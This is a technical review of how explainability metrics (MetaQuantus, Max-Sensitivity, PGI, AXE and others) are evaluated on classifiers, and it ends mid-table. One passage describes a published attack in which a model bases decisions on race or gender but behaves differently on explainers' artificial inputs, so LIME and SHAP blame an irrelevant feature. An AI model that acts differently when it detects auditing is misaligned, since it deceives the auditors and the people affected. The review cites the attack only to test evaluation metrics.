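Pointing-Game scores low partly because of how MetaQuantus treats a yes-or-no metric. A score of 0 can't get worse, so images on which the explainer already misses the box always count as failures after disruption. Ties may inflate the IEC after minor noise, because several explainers can all score 1 on an image, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would then keep them in the same order.

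### Scores that shift without changing the ranking

The Complexity metric, which measures the entropy of the attributions, shows the opposite pattern to Faithfulness Correlation. On ImageNet and MNIST, minor noise does not change its ranking of the explainers on any image. But its IAC in the MNIST input test is 0.009, and by that score alone it would be considered extremely unstable.

Both can be true if the noise moves nearly all the scores slightly in the same direction, which is enough for a very low p-value. Faint noise on the black background of a digit could easily do this. For example, Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's value, so it attributes nothing to a black pixel but a little to an almost black one. The attribution then spreads over more pixels, and the entropy rises on almost every image. This shift is harmless for someone who wants to know which explainer gives more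 concise explanations.

In the ImageNet input test, eight of the ten metrics have an IAC between 0.45 and 0.57 after minor noise, about the value that harmless random variation produces. This IAC makes up a quarter of the MC, so that quarter hardly distinguishes between these eight metrics.

Hedström and colleagues find it unsurprising that the complexity family scores lowest overall, since its calculations are so simple. However, the results for its two metrics, Sparseness and Complexity, are hard to reconcile. They measure nearly the same property on opposite scales, so an explanation that becomes more spread out should normally get worse on both. After input disruption on ImageNet, Sparseness gets worse in 65% of cases and Complexity in only 23%.

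### Scores that improve after disruption

Max-Sensitivity adds slight noise to an image ten times and takes the largest change in the explanation, so lower is better. When the model is disrupted on ImageNet, the metric's reversed IAC is 1.000, which means the scores changed as consistently as the test can detect. But only 2.3% of them got worse, and nearly all the others must have improved. The MC of 0.600 is an average that includes both values, so it doesn't show this improvement.

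A robustness metric may be right to rate explanations as more stable after a network's weights are scrambled. If the scrambled network's output hardly depends on the image, its explanations may also hardly change when the image does. MetaQuantus counts the higher rating as a failure of the metric, because it is based on the assumption that every kind of quality falls after disruption. That assumption makes more sense for faithfulness than for robustness.

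The other robustness metric, Local Lipschitz Estimate, complicates this account. It also takes the largest change in the explanation, but divides it by the size of the added noise, whereas Max-Sensitivity divides by the size of the image. Neither divisor depends on the model's weights, so the two metrics should react similarly when the weights are disrupted. Yet Local Lipschitz Estimate gets worse in 50% of cases in the same test, and in 66% to 79% on the other datasets. The difference probably comes from the settings, such as how much noise each metric adds, or from the software. These component scores support the complaint by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that the framework gives inconclusive results for robustness metrics.

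Pixel-Flipping raises a similar question, which matters more because this metric has the highest average on ImageNet. In the model test, 86% of its scores get worse after disruption. Lower scores are better for Pixel-Flipping, so the area under the curve must have grown. One would expect it to shrink, because disruption makes the network prefer another class. The probability of the original class then usually starts lower, and a curve that starts lower tends to enclose a smaller area.

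Hedström and colleagues say they reverse the comparison for metrics where lower is better, and give the robustness family as an example. If they did so for Pixel-Flipping, something else must have enlarged the area on most images. If they did not, the true share of worsened scores would be about 14% in the model test and 43% in the input test, and the metric's average on ImageNet would drop from 0.698 to about 0.59. Someone could check this in their public code.

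Hedström and colleagues suggest that the robustness and randomisation families do best because their metrics already contain some randomness, which may make them both more resilient and more reactive. Max-Sensitivity and Local Lipschitz Estimate add noise to the image, the Model Parameter Randomisation Test scrambles the model's weights, and Random Logit picks a random class. But randomness inside a metric can't be sufficient, because Faithfulness Correlation also relies on random draws and has the least stable rankings of all.

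### Choosing settings with the framework

Hedström and colleagues also used MC to tune Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. They tested twelve settings, combining three replacement values (black, random colours and the dataset's mean) with four numbers of pixels to replace (28, 52, 102 and 128). Replacing 102 pixels with the mean scored best, so they recommend it.

The recommendation is weak because the twelve settings scored similarly. Hedström and colleagues present this similarity as a finding, in contrast to earlier studies in which the settings of faithfulness metrics made a large difference. The two results are compatible because MC measures how steady each setting is by itself, and two equally steady settings can still rank explainers differently.

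This second effect can be large. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with Deletion, a metric similar to Pixel-Flipping, and found that the ranking of the explainers depended heavily on the replacement value.

They also prove that the problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its behaviour is completely known. If the metric replaces pixels with zero, removing a pixel changes the output by its weight times its value. The explainers that score best then take both into account, such as Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. If the metric adds random noise to the pixels instead, their original values no longer matter, and Saliency and its smoothed version, SmoothGrad, score best.

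Picard and colleagues then looked at Insertion, which starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. Its ranking of explainers stayed much the same across eleven replacement methods. But 80% of its score comes from images that are still very unlike anything the network saw in training. They argue that Insertion therefore favours explainers that bring the image back to something familiar in few steps, whatever the replacement value. This bias would help Insertion score well on a test of ranking stability.

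### Other networks, other explainers and agreement within families

Hedström and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the type of network by comparing a ResNet-18 with two transformer-based image models, ViT and SWIN, on ImageNet. Four localisation metrics had similar profiles on all three networks. Pointing-Game reacted poorly on each, and Relevance Mass Accuracy generally did better. Top-K Intersection and Relevance Rank Accuracy scored highest, by a narrow margin. Both measure the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, but Top-K Intersection uses a fixed number of pixels, while Relevance Rank Accuracy uses as many as the mask contains. In a similar comparison, Sparseness beat Complexity on all three networks.

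Hedström and colleagues conclude that MetaQuantus does not depend on the model architecture. Their evidence covers only two of the five families of metrics and leaves out faithfulness, where the rankings were least stable. They also used only two explainers at a time, so a metric that ranked them at random would keep the same order half the time.

The check on the choice of explainers has similar gaps. It left out ImageNet, and every set it tested included Gradient and had fewer than the six explainers in the main benchmark. The results support the claim that the differences between metrics hold when the explainers change, but only under these conditions.

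A last experiment tested whether metrics in the same family measure the same thing, a property psychologists call convergent validity. Earlier studies had correlated the metrics' scores and found little agreement, particularly among faithfulness metrics. Hedström and colleagues instead correlated the lists of IAC and IEC values and found higher correlations within families than between them, though with large variation.

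This shows that metrics in a family tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, but not that they agree about explainers. On MNIST in the input test, Pixel-Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation have the same order of strengths among their four values, so their rank correlation is 1. But Faithfulness Correlation ranks the explainers almost at random, so the two metrics are unlikely to agree on which explainer is best. On ImageNet, their rank correlation is −0.4. Such correlations vary widely because there are only four values to rank. The analysis by Shanklin and colleagues also gives a reason to expect low agreement on explainers, since faithfulness metrics can use different criteria for a good explanation.

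### Ten metrics on satellite images

Klotz and colleagues ran their tests on three datasets of satellite and aerial images, using a ResNet-50, two ResNet-18 models, and 512 images per test. Their five explainers were Occlusion, GradCAM, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden, while LRP and DeepLIFT pass the prediction back through the network layer by layer. They drew the input noise from a Gaussian distribution, which resembles the noise of real sensors.

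Their ten metrics overlap with the original ten. These are the average MCs over the three datasets:

| Family | Metrics and MC |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate 0.79, Average Sensitivity 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test (a newer variant) 0.68, Random Logit 0.60 |
| Complexity | Complexity 0.63, Sparseness 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Iterative Removal of Features 0.60, Faithfulness Estimate 0.56 |
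| Localisation | Relevance Rank Accuracy 0.52, Top-K Intersection 0.51 |

Robustness again ranks first, which is reasonable evidence that this part of the original result carries over to other images. The order within the complexity family is reversed. The localisation metrics score at the level of a constant metric. Klotz and colleagues explain that a field or a forest often fills the whole image, so the mask covers every pixel. Every top-ranked pixel then lies inside the mask, so Top-K Intersection is 1 for any explanation. The effect is clearest in the dataset with the fewest classes per image, 1.71 on average. This result supports the mask account more firmly than the cMNIST comparison does, because the score of 1 follows from the metric's definition.

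Complexity metrics have a related problem with such images. For a picture of a forest, Occlusion highlighted all the trees and got a Sparseness score of 0.08, while LRP concentrated on one small area and got 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP heatmap misleading, even though it got the better score.

Klotz and colleagues' reading of the faithfulness results is less convincing. On one dataset, Iterative Removal of Features, which removes groups of neighbouring pixels in order of importance, had an IAC of 1.0 and an IEC of 0.01 after disruption. They take the high IAC to mean that the scores did not change. But they report low IAC values for the localisation metrics because those scores do not change, so an IAC of 1.0 must mean a consistent change. As with Max-Sensitivity, nearly all the scores seem to have improved.

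Klotz and colleagues then varied the settings of Iterative Removal of Features on the same dataset. Removing the most important regions first gave an MC of 0.58 when they were replaced with random colours, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean. They recommend removing the least important regions first and replacing them with the mean, which gave 0.75. They argue that when a class covers most of the image, the model can still recognise it without its most important regions, because the remaining ones look the same.

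The version with the highest MC closely resembles the metric on which Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector, a filter with no access to the model, scored so well. Both use the same removal order and the same kind of replacement value. Tomsett and colleagues used small photographs and removed single pixels, so their result may not carry over, but the similarity is still a reason for caution.

Klotz and colleagues found a similar case in their own data. Average Sensitivity, the mean change in an explanation over noisy copies of the image, has the joint second-highest MC, but on two of the three datasets it scored random importance values better than any of the five real explainers. They stress that the framework can't establish whether a metric is valid, and that its results are "indicative rather than definitive".

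### Text, tables and time series

Hedström and colleagues tested only image classifiers but planned to extend the work to text, tables and time series. Part of the difficulty is that some metrics assume image-like data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used five metrics to compare three explainers on 32 tabular datasets. They left out localisation because a row of a table has no regions. To run their version of Pixel-Flipping, they had to reshape each row so that the software would treat it as an image. They used the metrics to judge the explainers and did not test the metrics themselves.

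For time series, *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) lists which metrics each software package offers. Quantus, the library that supplied the metrics for the MetaQuantus benchmark, covers many of them, including Pixel-Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and Local Lipschitz Estimate, but their inclusion in the library does not show that they are reliable on time series.

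The perturbation tests would also need new kinds of noise for tabular data and text. Adding 0.001 to a pixel leaves a plausible image, but adding it to a column that records whether someone is married gives an impossible value, and a small number can't be added to a word at all.

*SIFT* (2026) applies the same two-sided logic, without using MetaQuantus, to detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. One set of changes to the text should leave the verdict unchanged, and another set, which auditors check independently, should reverse it. The second set improves on disruptive noise because the right response to each change is known in advance.

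*SIFT* also differs in combining the two sides with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either side is low. A detector that never changes its verdict gets 0 instead of 0.5. Taking the harmonic mean of MetaQuantus's average resilience and average reactivity values would cut Pointing-Game's score in the ImageNet model test from 0.48 to 0.12, but Pixel-Flipping's only from 0.77 to 0.74.

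## Stability metrics tested on perfect and on random explanations

MetaQuantus reached no clear conclusion about stability metrics, which it calls robustness metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested two of these metrics on a perfect explanation and on pure noise. Both metrics passed the first test and failed the second. The failure is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems, but stability scores have a more serious weakness that neither test examines.

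### Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define Max-Sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

Max-Sensitivity(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here E(x) is the explanation for input x, and the bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Avg-Sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over n noisy copies of the input:

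Avg-Sensitivity(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ‖E(x′ₖ) − E(x)‖

Lower is better for both metrics, and 0 means that the explanation did not change. Suppose an explainer attributes 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 to the four patches of the dog photograph. For three noisy copies, it returns (0.47, 0.24, 0.10, 0), (0.50, 0.23, 0.10, 0) and (0.44, 0.28, 0.10, 0). The distances from the original explanation are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10, so Max-Sensitivity is 0.10 and Avg-Sensitivity is 0.06.

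No program can try every possible x′, so the software draws a limited number of copies at random. The measured maximum can therefore be lower than the true maximum, but never higher.

Neither formula has an upper limit. Multiplying all of an explainer's attributions by ten also multiplies its scores by ten, although its heatmaps look the same.

### The Perfect Explanation Test

The first test needs a model whose true explanation is known, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a decision tree. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, which in this case was a single pixel.

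The tree was trained on TXUXIv3, a set of 50,000 artificial images with another 2,000 for validation. The images show squares, crosses and circles on textured backgrounds, and the tree had to predict a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much of each pattern an image contains. The best tree had 64,337 nodes and was 3,064 levels deep. Its predictions on the validation images were off by 0.033 on average.

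The explanation of one prediction follows the tree's path from the first question to the last. Each question on the path receives credit according to how much it changes the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the training examples are at that point in the tree. A pixel's attribution is the total credit of the questions about it. The resulting heatmaps show a few scattered pixels.

The path records exactly which pixels the tree used. How much credit each pixel gets is more of a convention, because one could divide the credit along the path in other ways. The paper also does not explain how it applied Gini impurity, a measure for categories, to a tree that predicts a number.

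The expected score was 0, and both metrics gave 0.000.

This expectation assumes that an accurate explanation is also stable, which is not true for every input to a decision tree. If the tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, then images with 0.499 and 0.501 at that pixel take different branches, and their true explanations can differ completely. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove more generally that if a model's output jumps under arbitrarily small changes to the input, any explanation that tracks the output must jump too. A tree's predictions can jump at each of its thresholds, so 0 is the right score only for images that the noise does not push across a threshold.

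### The Random Output Test

The second test uses no model. For each image, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues drew random attributions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a random "prediction" from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They expected a score of 1, which they took to mean complete instability.

| Test | Expected score | Max-Sensitivity | Avg-Sensitivity |
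|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Explanation Test | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random Output Test | 1 | 0.011 ± 0.003 | 0.010 ± 0.003 |

A metric passes if the expected score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the measured one. The intervals in the second test reach no higher than 0.011, so both metrics fail by a wide margin. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics can't detect that random explanations are unstable and are unreliable overall.

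The random predictions play no part in this result, because neither formula contains the model's prediction. Everything depends on the random attributions.

### Where the score of 0.011 comes from

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say the metrics hide the instability because they consider only a small neighbourhood, the noisy copies whose prediction differs from the original by less than a threshold. But their formulas restrict the distance between the inputs, not between the predictions. In any case, the restriction could not make a random explainer look stable. If the explainer draws new numbers for every copy, its explanation changes just as much for an almost identical copy as for a very different one.

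The formulas predict a much higher score than the published 0.011. If an image has 10,000 pixels and two independent sets of random attributions, each with a variance of 1, the difference at each pixel has a variance of 2. The squared differences then add up to about 20,000, and the distance is the square root of that, about 141. If the explainer instead reused the same random numbers for every copy, the distance would be exactly 0. The published score matches neither value, so the software probably rescaled something.

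The most likely explanation is that it divided by the length of the image as a vector. The MetaQuantus benchmark's version of Max-Sensitivity does this, but the formulas that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues print do not. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and a typical value is 128, an image of 10,000 pixels has a length of 128 × √10,000 = 12,800, and 141 divided by 12,800 is 0.011. The number of pixels cancels out, so the match does not depend on the choice of 10,000.

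This account would also explain why the maximum and the mean almost coincide, since the distances between random explanations are all nearly the same in such a long vector. The spread of 0.003 would reflect differences in brightness between images. The whole account is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and confirming it would require running the code.

If this is right, the first test could hardly have failed. When the impurity falls steadily along a path, the credits add up to at most 1, so two entirely different explanations are at most about 1.4 apart. Dividing 1.4 by 12,800 gives about 0.0001, which rounds to 0.000 in a table. The published result would have been the same even if the tree's explanations had changed completely on every image.

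### Is 1 the right score for noise?

The expected score of 1 would be right for a scale with fixed ends, but neither metric has an upper limit, so it does not follow from their definitions. The next table shows the scores that random attributions on an image of 10,000 pixels would get under several versions of the metric, calculated from the formulas with a typical pixel value of half the maximum.

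| Version of the metric | New random numbers for each copy | Same random numbers for every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, as Yeh and colleagues define it | 141 | 0 |
| Divided by the size of the image, pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Divided by the size of the image, pixels from 0 to 1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Divided by the size of the original explanation | 1.4 | 0 |
| Cosine distance, which compares only directions | 1.0 | 0 |

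Only the cosine distance gives the expected 1, because two random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. Under the second and third versions, the same noise looks almost perfectly stable or very unstable depending on how the images are stored.

The best defence of the metrics is that people use them to compare explainers, which the test does not do. In the published results, random explanations scored worse than perfect ones on Max-Sensitivity (0.011 against 0.000), and the confidence intervals do not overlap, so anyone using the metric to choose between the two would have chosen correctly. Dividing by image size does not affect comparisons on the same image, because it shrinks every explainer's score by the same factor.

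This defence has limits. The random attributions were much larger than the tree's, and larger attributions score worse on these metrics even when they are equally stable, so the correct order may be partly due to scale. A researcher who sees only the score 0.011 also cannot tell that it came from random attributions. On two of the three datasets used by Klotz and colleagues, random importance values scored better on Avg-Sensitivity than every real explainer. That result does not depend on any expected score, so it is stronger evidence against using the metric to choose an explainer.

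The Random Output Test would be better with a relative pass mark. One could rescale every explanation to the same length and require the random explainer to score far worse than any real one. The plain distance would pass easily if the random explainer drew new numbers for each copy. It would fail if the explainer reused the same numbers, and rescaling cannot fix this, as the last column of the table shows.

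### Random numbers that never change

Sengupta and colleagues treat this case formally. They measure an explainer's drift, Δ, which is the average distance between its explanations before and after a small change, and convert it into a reliability score of 1/(1 + Δ). An explainer that never changes gets the maximum of 1. They then set out four axioms for a reliable explainer, which amount to the following:

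- A small change to the input should change the explanation only a little.
- If two features carry the same information, the explanation should treat them consistently.
- A small update to the model should change the explanation only a little.
- A small shift in the data as a whole should change the average explanation only a little.

An explainer can draw one random number per feature, once, and return those numbers forever. For a model that forecasts electricity demand from temperature and wind speed, it might draw 0.7 for temperature and −0.2 for wind speed. These values stay the same when the thermometer reads 3.1 degrees instead of 3.0, when engineers retrain the model, and when winter turns to spring. The drift is 0 each time because the explainer ignores both the input and the model, so the explainer satisfies the first, third and fourth axioms perfectly.

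If the temperature in Fahrenheit replaces wind speed, the second feature only repeats the first. One can explain both features and then delete the duplicate's attribution, or delete the duplicate first and then explain what is left. Under the remaining axiom, the second in the list, the results of these two procedures should converge as the two features become identical.

If we explain first and delete afterwards, the remaining value is 0.7. If we delete first, the model has only one feature, and the explainer has to generate a new list of random numbers for it, say 0.1. The gap of 0.6 always remains, so the explainer fails.

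It would pass this version of the axiom if it reused 0.7 for the single feature. The proof by Sengupta and colleagues also relies on a second reading, in which identical features should receive equal attributions, so 0.7 and −0.2 would fail. But an explainer that returns 0.5 for every feature of every input meets this requirement too, and it satisfies all four axioms even though its output contains no information about any model.

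The second axiom, which requires equal attributions for identical features, can also penalise an accurate explanation. Sengupta and colleagues give a counterexample for the explainer DeepLIFT, using a linear model with two identical features and unequal weights. If the model computes 3 times the first feature plus 1 times the second, and both features equal 2, DeepLIFT attributes 6 to the first and 2 to the second. These are exactly the features' contributions to the output, but they violate the axiom because they are unequal. If both features record temperature, equal attributions make sense for someone who wants to know how much temperature matters overall, but they hide the model's heavier reliance on one of the two columns from someone who wants to know how it works.

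### Stable because accurate, or stable because empty

Unlike the fixed random baseline, the one in the experiments of Sengupta and colleagues drifted under input noise, by 7.1 on brain recordings, 32.6 on motion-sensor data and 6.4 on electricity load. These drifts correspond to reliability scores of about 0.12, 0.03 and 0.14, whereas an explainer that draws its numbers only once would have scored 1 on all three. The two explainers are equally uninformative, and their stability scores differ only because they draw their numbers at different times.

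In a second comparison, Sengupta and colleagues measured how stable the explanations were from one time step to the next and how useful they were, meaning how well an explainer's highest-ranked features could predict the target. They report usefulness as R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Explainer | Stability over time (maximum 1) | R² from its top features |
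|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In these four cases, the more stable the explainer, the less useful its ranking. This is not a general law, because the three baselines were chosen to make this point, and a good explanation may need to change when its input changes over time. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their table casts some doubt on "necessary", because its most useful explainer is also its least stable.

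When Yeh and colleagues introduced Max-Sensitivity, they pointed out its main difficulty, which is that a "vacuous constant explanation" gets the best possible score. They therefore pair it with infidelity, on which a constant or a fixed random vector would normally do badly.

The pairing matters even for ordinary explainers, because simply averaging an explainer's output over many slightly noisy copies of the input improves its stability score, whether or not the explanation becomes more faithful. Yeh and colleagues show that a moderate amount of this smoothing can also lower infidelity, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey reconcile the two by asking what the explanation should be faithful to. A smoothed explanation may describe the model's average behaviour around an input well but its behaviour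 at that exact input badly.

A low Max-Sensitivity has at least three possible causes. The model may behave steadily around the input and the explanation may reflect this, smoothing may have removed real detail, or the explanation may have nothing to do with the model. A high value is also ambiguous, since the explainer may be erratic or the model may really change its behaviour nearby, as a decision tree does at a threshold. The score can show whether an explanation changes when the input does. That is enough to detect an explainer that draws new random numbers each time, provided that the explainers being compared give attributions on the same scale.

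## Whether metrics rank a random explainer last

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still contain no information about the model. Metrics therefore also need discriminative power, meaning that their scores separate better explanations from worse ones. The simplest test is to include a random explainer in a comparison. The metric should rank it last, unless one of the real explainers is systematically wrong.

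Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran this test on four datasets, which cover loan applicants (German Credit), home-equity borrowers (HELOC), incomes (Adult Income) and criminal defendants (COMPAS). For each dataset they explained a neural network and a logistic regression, which weights the features and adds them up. They compared a random explainer with Gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction among the features.

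Agarwal, Ley and colleagues had already released these explainers as benchmark software in *OpenXAI* (2022), with eight faithfulness metrics and three stability metrics. Two of the faithfulness metrics measure how the model reacts to noise, and the other six compare an explanation with a reference. Rawal and colleagues conclude that none of the eight faithfulness metrics reliably distinguishes the random explainer from the rest.

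### PGI, PGU and the size of the noise

The two noise-based metrics are the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the model's predicted probability, and x′ is a copy of the input with random noise added to the k top-ranked features. A higher score is better. PGU adds the noise to all the other features instead, so a lower score is better. Agarwal and colleagues rescale the features to run from 0 to 1, use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and average over 100 noisy copies. According to *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024), such sampling is inaccurate unless it uses many copies.

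Suppose a model adds 0.6 times income and 0.1 times age to a constant. The noise moves a feature by 0.08 on average. With k = 1, PGI is 0.048 for an explanation that ranks income first and 0.008 for one that ranks age first. A random explainer would average 0.028.

Rawal and colleagues report that PGI and PGU rank the random explainer particularly well, and they attribute this to the size of the noise. They illustrate the problem with four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct explanation must rank the first feature highest. At the point (2, 2), noise of 0.1 almost never pushes that feature below 0, so PGI is 0 for both the correct explanation and the wrong one. Noise of 2 would change the output 16% of the time, but it would also create many points in the empty space between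 the clusters, where it is unclear whether the model's behaviour matters.

This example exaggerates the problem, because its model jumps straight from 0 to 1. The models in the benchmark output probabilities, which usually shift a little even under faint noise. The PGI values that Agarwal and colleagues published for the same datasets also look different:

| Dataset and model | Random | SHAP | Gradient×Input | Gradient |
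|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| HELOC, neural network | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.081 |
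| Adult Income, neural network | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.090 |

The random explainer has the lowest PGI of the seven explainers in seven of the eight rows. In the remaining row, SHAP is lower by 0.001, which is within the standard error. Rawal and colleagues show their results only as plots of standardised scores, so it is hard to tell where the difference comes from. They may have used different settings or a later version of the software.

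The table does support a weaker complaint, that PGI barely separates SHAP from random numbers for the neural networks on HELOC and Adult Income. This is probably because PGI measures how sensitive the model is to a feature, while SHAP measures how much the feature's current value contributed. SHAP can therefore score badly on PGI without being wrong. For example, if someone's income equals the reference value, SHAP attributes nothing to income, even if the model is very sensitive to it.

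Rawal and colleagues also argue that metrics like PGI are inherently biased toward certain explainers. Many such metrics measure the error in predicting the model's output near the input from the attributions, and one can always define an explainer that minimises this error. With squared error and Gaussian noise, that explainer is LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, adds that a suitable choice of noise makes PGI reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly.

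This argument fits infidelity better than PGI. PGI uses only the list of top-ranked features, so explainers that choose the same features get the same score, even if they assign those features different values. The broader point still holds, since Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do best on PGI on average.

### Six metrics that need a reference explanation

The other six metrics compare an explanation with a reference treated as correct, which for a logistic regression is the model's coefficients. A neural network has no such reference, so these metrics apply to only half of the benchmark.

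Suppose the coefficients are 0.7 for income, −0.5 for debt and 0.1 for age, and an explanation gives the same features 0.2, −0.6 and 0.3. Ignoring signs, the order from largest to smallest is income, debt, age for the coefficients and debt, age, income for the explanation. The table gives the six scores, using the top two features where a metric needs a cut-off. The last column is a count from Agarwal and colleagues' results.

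| Metric | What it measures | Score in the example | Datasets where random is last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1/2 | 4 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if the signs also match | 1/2 | 4 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Share of top features in the same position | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, if the signs also match | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | −0.5 | 3 of 4 |
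| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/3 | 3 of 4 |

Three of the six metrics pass on every dataset, again a better result than Rawal and colleagues describe. Rank agreement does worst. On HELOC, it gives the random explainer 0.046 and SHAP 0.029. A random ranking of 23 features puts each feature in the right position with probability 1/23, or about 0.043, so SHAP scores below chance. Signed rank agreement puts SHAP ahead because random signs are wrong half the time, which lowers the random explainer's score to 0.024 while SHAP's stays at 0.029.

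Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients get perfect or nearly perfect scores on all six metrics. This is true almost by definition, because the metrics use the logistic regression's coefficients as the reference, and the model's gradient is those coefficients multiplied by a constant.

Rawal and colleagues also object that the reference is the same for every person in the dataset, although the explanations are supposed to be about individual predictions. They add that the metrics use only order and sign, so an explanation gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

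### AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose their own metric, AXE, which needs neither a reference nor artificial inputs. It treats an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For a loan applicant whose explanation ranks income and debt on top, AXE works as follows:

1. Delete every column of the dataset except income and debt.
2. Find the k applicants who are most similar in these two columns.
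3. Predict the model's decision for this applicant from the decisions it made for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual decision.

AXE repeats this for every applicant, using the top features of that applicant's own explanation, and computes the share of correct predictions. To avoid choosing how many top features to use, one can compute the score for every possible number and take the area under the curve.

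In the example with four clusters, AXE scores the correct explanation at about 1.0. If an explanation ranks the second feature first, the neighbours of the point (2, 2) come in equal numbers from two clusters with opposite outputs, so the score is about 0.5. The result holds for any number of neighbours up to 10,000.

Rawal and colleagues present the random explainer as a check that the eight earlier metrics fail, but they give no figures for how far below the other explainers AXE places it. Their second experiment, which repeats a published attack on LIME and SHAP, provides firmer evidence. In this attack, a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as race or gender when given real data, but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that these explainers generate. The explainers then attribute the decisions to an irrelevant feature.

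The researchers knew which feature each model used, so they could write correct and misleading explanations by hand. In all ten combinations of dataset and attack, AXE scored the correct explanation (at least 0.955) higher than the misleading one (at most 0.765). PGI failed to do so in three combinations and PGU in seven. The test favors AXE because the attack relies on artificial inputs, which AXE does not use.

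The main objection to AXE is that a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the value of an applicant's car closely follows income. An explanation that names the car's value would score almost as well as one that names income. Similarly, if a model uses race, an explanation in a fairness audit could name a harmless-looking feature that closely tracks race and still score well. Correlated features also make a random explainer more likely to pick a useful substitute by luck. This objection concerns AXE's validity rather than its reliability.

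AXE has other blind spots:

- It selects top features by absolute value and then ignores the numbers, so an explanation with every sign reversed gets the same score.
- Its chance level depends on the model. If a model approves 90% of applicants, a useless explanation scores about 0.9 with many neighbours, because most neighbours are approvals.
- The published algorithm does not exclude an applicant from their own neighbours. With one neighbour, every explanation would then be perfect, so the software presumably does exclude them.

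### From one random explainer to graded damage

Ranking the random explainer last is an easy test for a metric. PGI passes it for the logistic regression on German Credit, where all six real explainers score 0.026 and the random one scores 0.011. But because the six scores are the same, they don't help in choosing among the real explainers. Finding out how small a difference a metric can detect requires explanations that are only partly bad.

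Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damage explanations by known amounts. They first turn each explanation into a predictor. This is easy for partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), because both give one curve per feature showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. PDP averages the model's output over the data while changing one feature. ALE adds up small changes in output within narrow ranges of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of values.

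To predict the model's output for a person, one reads each curve at that person's values and adds the results to the model's average output. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of diabetes is 0.35, and for one patient the curves give +0.20 for glucose, +0.05 for weight and −0.03 for age. The prediction is then 0.57. The score is the R² between such predictions and the model's real outputs, measured on data that was not used to compute the explanation.

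SHAP and LIME give separate attributions for each person, so Selbæk and Hammer first turn them into curves. For each feature, they sort people into 20 groups by the feature's value and average the attributions within each group. They fit only a constant to the model's outputs, because a flexible predictor could make up for a poor explanation.

They then made two worthless versions of each explanation. One shuffles the values within each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The other replaces the curve with random noise of the same spread. These are the average R² values over 13 real datasets and four types of model:

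| Explainer | Intact | Shuffled values | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
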